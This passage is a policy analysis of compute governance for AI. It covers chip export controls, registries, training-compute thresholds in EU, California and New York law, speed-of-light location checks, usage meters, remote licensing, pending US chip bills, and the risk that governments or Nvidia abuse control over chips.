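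How much an accelerator ban could achieve depends on how much more efficient AI chips are than CPUs. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws a little over 25 megawatts. The table shows how much power CPUs would need to do the same work for three sizes of efficiency gap. Dally and colleagues found the sevenfold gap in image recognition, and the other two are within CSET's range for AI chips.

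| Energy used by CPUs, relative to accelerators | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 7 times | 180 megawatts |
| 100 times | 2.6 gigawatts |
| 1,000 times | 26 gigawatts |

A determined government could supply 180 megawatts, so if the gap were sevenfold, the ban would be expensive and inconvenient for it but would not stop it. The 26 gigawatts at the top of the range would take about 25 large nuclear reactors. Few benchmarks now compare CPUs with accelerators on large models, so the strength of this part of the argument is uncertain.

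Supply chain concentration depends less on specialization, because TSMC and ASML dominate the manufacture of all advanced chips, including those in phones. Accelerators use most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only a small share of its advanced logic dies. Restrictions on that memory or packaging would therefore affect AI almost exclusively, while restrictions on advanced logic dies would mostly affect other products.

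### Reporting and tracking

Several parties know something about a large training run, and a regulator can check their reports against one another.

| Who reports | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Who bought the chips | Whether the buyer resold them |
| Data center owner | Where the chips are and how much power they use | What a tenant runs on them |
| Cloud provider | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Whether the customer also rents elsewhere |
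| Model developer | How much computation the training used | Little, but it has a reason to understate the total |

The United States required some of this information under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies had to report the location and total computing power of clusters above a threshold, initially set at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision.

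Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so Sastry and colleagues also discuss "know your customer" rules, like those for banks. A cloud provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done from the number of chips rented and the rental time, without seeing any of the customer's data. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. A regulator could ask about any customer whose maximum is above a legal threshold. The November 2026 export rule on remote access takes a similar approach to some foreign customers.

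A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip and update the record after each sale. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose that an owner of 10,000 chips has secretly sold 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose or borrow replacements in time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the US bill for allowing "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice.

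Tracking of exported chips has so far been patchy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the export-control agency BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device in the packaging can reveal a diverted delivery, but it cannot track the chips once a buyer unpacks and resells them.

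Nvidia has also started asking questions that a regulator might ask. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia requires neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before allocating them any chips.

### Thresholds on training computation

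Laws that regulate advanced models need a way to identify those models before anyone knows what they can do. Training computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

| Law | Operations used in training | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the European Commission's guidelines | More than 10²³ | Indicates a general-purpose model, whose developer must document it | In force |
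| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Developers can challenge the EU's presumption by arguing that their model does not pose systemic risk. California's count includes later fine-tuning, and the state's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

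The time needed to reach a threshold is

$$t=\frac{C}{N\times P\times u}$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each chip and *u* the share of that speed the training run achieves. The table assumes a share of 40% and 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a B200 about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

| Threshold | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s |
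|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 116 days |

A university with 1,000 H100s could easily train a model that meets the EU's definition of general-purpose, but would need most of a year to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Only an organization with tens of thousands of chips could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a reasonable time. The chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in under two days if they all worked on one run.

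Strong models can also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

These laws also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, unlike the US export rules. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may therefore reach the threshold in half the time, although each operation is less precise.

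### Location checks

A government could also require designers to build enforcement features into the chips themselves. Location checks are the closest to wide use. The leading method relies on the speed of light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

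Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this timing method as harder to fake than GPS and precise enough to enforce export controls.

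Nvidia has a working tool based partly on this idea. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is software for monitoring GPUs across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server data with communication delays to assess whether GPUs are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that the tool covers about 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

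The most detailed assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared methods of tracking chips on accuracy, security, repeatability and how well regulators could verify the result. They judged a central system of location signals, backed by physical inspections, the strongest option. Video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips did worse. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a country but not a building.

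CSET concludes that the system would cost a feasible but "non-trivial" amount and would help mainly by giving investigators leads. It also says that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. One limitation is that an unresponsive chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected for security reasons. If, out of 100,000 chips, 2,000 were unresponsive for innocent reasons and 500 because they had been smuggled, only one lead in five would point to a crime, and investigators would have to check every lead. BIS has few people to do this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

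CSET recommends that one body should know the intended location of every chip, even after it has been resold several times, and that an independent organization approved by BIS should run the servers. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking on its own customers.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone. Rules about remote customers, such as the one BIS issued in November, address who uses the chips.

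### Metering and remote licensing

A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs and keep a signed record. Adding up the records from a cluster would show whether its owner could have trained a model above a legal threshold. Without meters, a registry gives only a loose upper limit on the computing done. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so an annual count of the chips can't rule out a run above California's threshold. A meter could show that the chips were idle half the time, but not easily whether they worked on one large model or thousands of small jobs, unless it also recorded how much data they exchanged.

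Remote licensing would go further. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license, signed by a regulator, that expired on a set date or after a set number of operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use up a license for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. The owner would then have to apply for another, and the regulator could refuse if the chip had moved or the owner had broken a rule. Sastry and colleagues include hardware-based remote enforcement among their examples, along with limits on the links between chips and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run.

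Commercial products use parts of this design. In 2023, Intel started selling server processors with built-in accelerators that customers could pay to switch on. But those customers had little reason to attack the mechanism, while an owner who wants to evade an export control has a strong motive to do so and physical access to the chip.

Technical limits on chips have a poor record against owners who try to defeat them. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some of its gaming GPUs could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to keep miners from buying them all. Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining software had restored full speed. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a method that lets an attacker with physical access to a server extract secret keys from the protected parts of its Intel or AMD processor.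 Location checks, meters and licenses all depend on such keys.

A feature can be useful even if it can be broken. At the smuggling premium Epoch AI found, a $30,000 chip sells for an extra $15,000 to $30,000. If defeating the feature cost more than that per chip, smuggling would no longer be profitable. That cost depends on the design, and especially on whether one successful attack works on every chip of the same model.

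Nvidia's H800 was one unintended test of limiting the links between chips. Its slower link did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model. A tighter limit might work, but it would also hurt customers who run large models on many chips.

### Bills in Congress

No US law yet requires features of this kind, but that could change soon. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman quotes the main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The department could choose location signals, audits or another method. The provision covers exports and transfers, so chips already abroad seem to be exempt unless they change owners.

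The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it but never put that in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its announcement about neoclouds two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, at least for location checks.

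Lawmakers want to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits on remote access, and 30 days for Congress to block other licenses |
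| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allied countries to adopt similar rules |

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the plan the last lawmaker approval it needed. The text of the defense package was expected within days, so none of the three bills was law in early December.

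Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified operating license before they connect. It would be the first serious attempt in Congress at remote licensing, which poses much harder security problems than a location check.

### Falling computation requirements

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that have it over time. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both the California and EU thresholds. Distillation can bring models with the same ability below the thresholds sooner.

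Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so new abilities should still usually appear first in models trained with a great deal of computation. In this example, regulators would have about two years to study a dangerous ability before it cost a tenth as much to develop. That might be enough time to fix vulnerable software, but perhaps not to prepare for a new biological threat.

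Lowering the computation threshold would catch models trained with less computation, but also many harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing any controlled technology. They also concede that some specialized models could be dangerous with little computation, and chip rules would miss those at any sensible threshold. Regulators would need other methods for these models, such as testing them directly.

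### Inference and distributed training

A threshold on training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses afterward. Some models now give better answers when they reason for longer, so a developer can improve results by using more computation for inference. Inference was already the larger part of the work in the estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected. It accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Nvidia estimated its share of the work at 80% to 90%.

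Chip tracking covers inference better than training thresholds do, because serving millions of users takes as many chips as a large training run. Tracking can't cover a single user with a downloaded model, because one server with eight B200s can run a model as large as GLM-5, and a registry strict enough to follow every such server would burden thousands of ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues accept this gap, since they would exclude small-scale computing altogether.

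Developers could also split a training run across many sites. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 29 days takes 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts. With 100 sites, each would need 1,000 chips and 1.3 megawatts, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary data center. Sastry and colleagues agree that this could undermine detection by power use or satellite.

Training a model across distant sites would do less damage to other tools than to reporting rules for single large clusters. The laws in the EU and California apply to a developer's total training compute, wherever the chips are. The number of chips also stays the same, so a registry or a cloud provider's records would still include them. Training this way requires methods that exchange much less data. If those methods become as good as ordinary training, the reporting rules will lose much of their value, and regulators will have to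 add up linked sites, as BIS already does in its November rule.

### More designers and separate supply chains

Google, Amazon and others now design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, so a rule that depends on Nvidia's cooperation would not cover them. Each designer would have to build in the same location check or license, because anyone who wanted to avoid the rule would choose the chip with the weakest version. Startups' chips may also fall outside the legal definitions. Regulators would probably need a common standard, which takes time to write.

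But nearly all of these designers use TSMC, so a government could require proof that a design meets the standard before TSMC produces it. Custom chips can also be easier to track than GPUs, since Google and Amazon keep most of theirs in their own data centers. The shift to custom chips is a bigger problem when designers sell to many buyers, as Google has begun to do.

American controls are harder to apply to chips from a separate supply chain. Huawei has no reason to include an American location check, and tracking American chips gives other countries a reason to prefer Huawei's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and mentioned the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether such measures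 would preserve global trust in American technology.

Evidence on whether export controls cause countries to build their own chips is mixed. Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that allowing H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push for its own AI hardware and software. If China pursues independence whether the rules tighten or loosen, the controls are probably a smaller cause than critics suppose. However, Tang and Tran reported this only a month after the policy changed, and few H200s had reached China even by July.

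Countries that lack China's resources have fewer alternatives. A cloud company in Malaysia that disliked tracking would have to choose between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, which are scarce and have worse software. It might accept a location check but refuse a chip that Washington could switch off.

### Abuse of control over chips

A government that can stop dangerous AI projects can also stop its critics' projects, favor friendly companies or threaten other countries. Sastry and colleagues list centralization of power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. The risk is greater with remote licenses than with reporting rules, because a license lets officials shut chips off instead of just giving them information. A thief who stole the signing keys could also shut chips off.

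Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that the act contains no such switch. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private messages, because a location check does not decrypt anything. This is a good reply for location checks, but it would not apply to Foster's planned licenses, which would control whether a chip can operate.

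Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risks from AI, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it soon. They propose that countries jointly build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to halt advanced AI development everywhere. Controls on specialized chips would be one of its main parts, and the halt would fail if CPUs or unregulated chips could do the work.

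Barnett and Scher count a permanent authoritarian regime among the disasters to avoid. They rate that kind of risk as medium even under their preferred plan, and as high if the United States races alone to control advanced AI. The comparison depends on their view that an international system would divide power better than a national one, and on their high estimate of the danger from AI. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could accept these ratings and still decide that having an off switch is more dangerous than not having one.

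Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments limit any such system by leaving small-scale computing alone, using methods that protect privacy, and applying controls in advance only where punishing harm afterward would come too late. They also want legal safeguards on every control. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, though it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

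Private companies need similar limits. According to Faisal, Nvidia can take back chips if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule, and it has not published its new requirements. A cloud company that thinks Nvidia has treated it unfairly has no regulatory decision to appeal, and Nvidia's rivals have too few spare chips to be an easy alternative.
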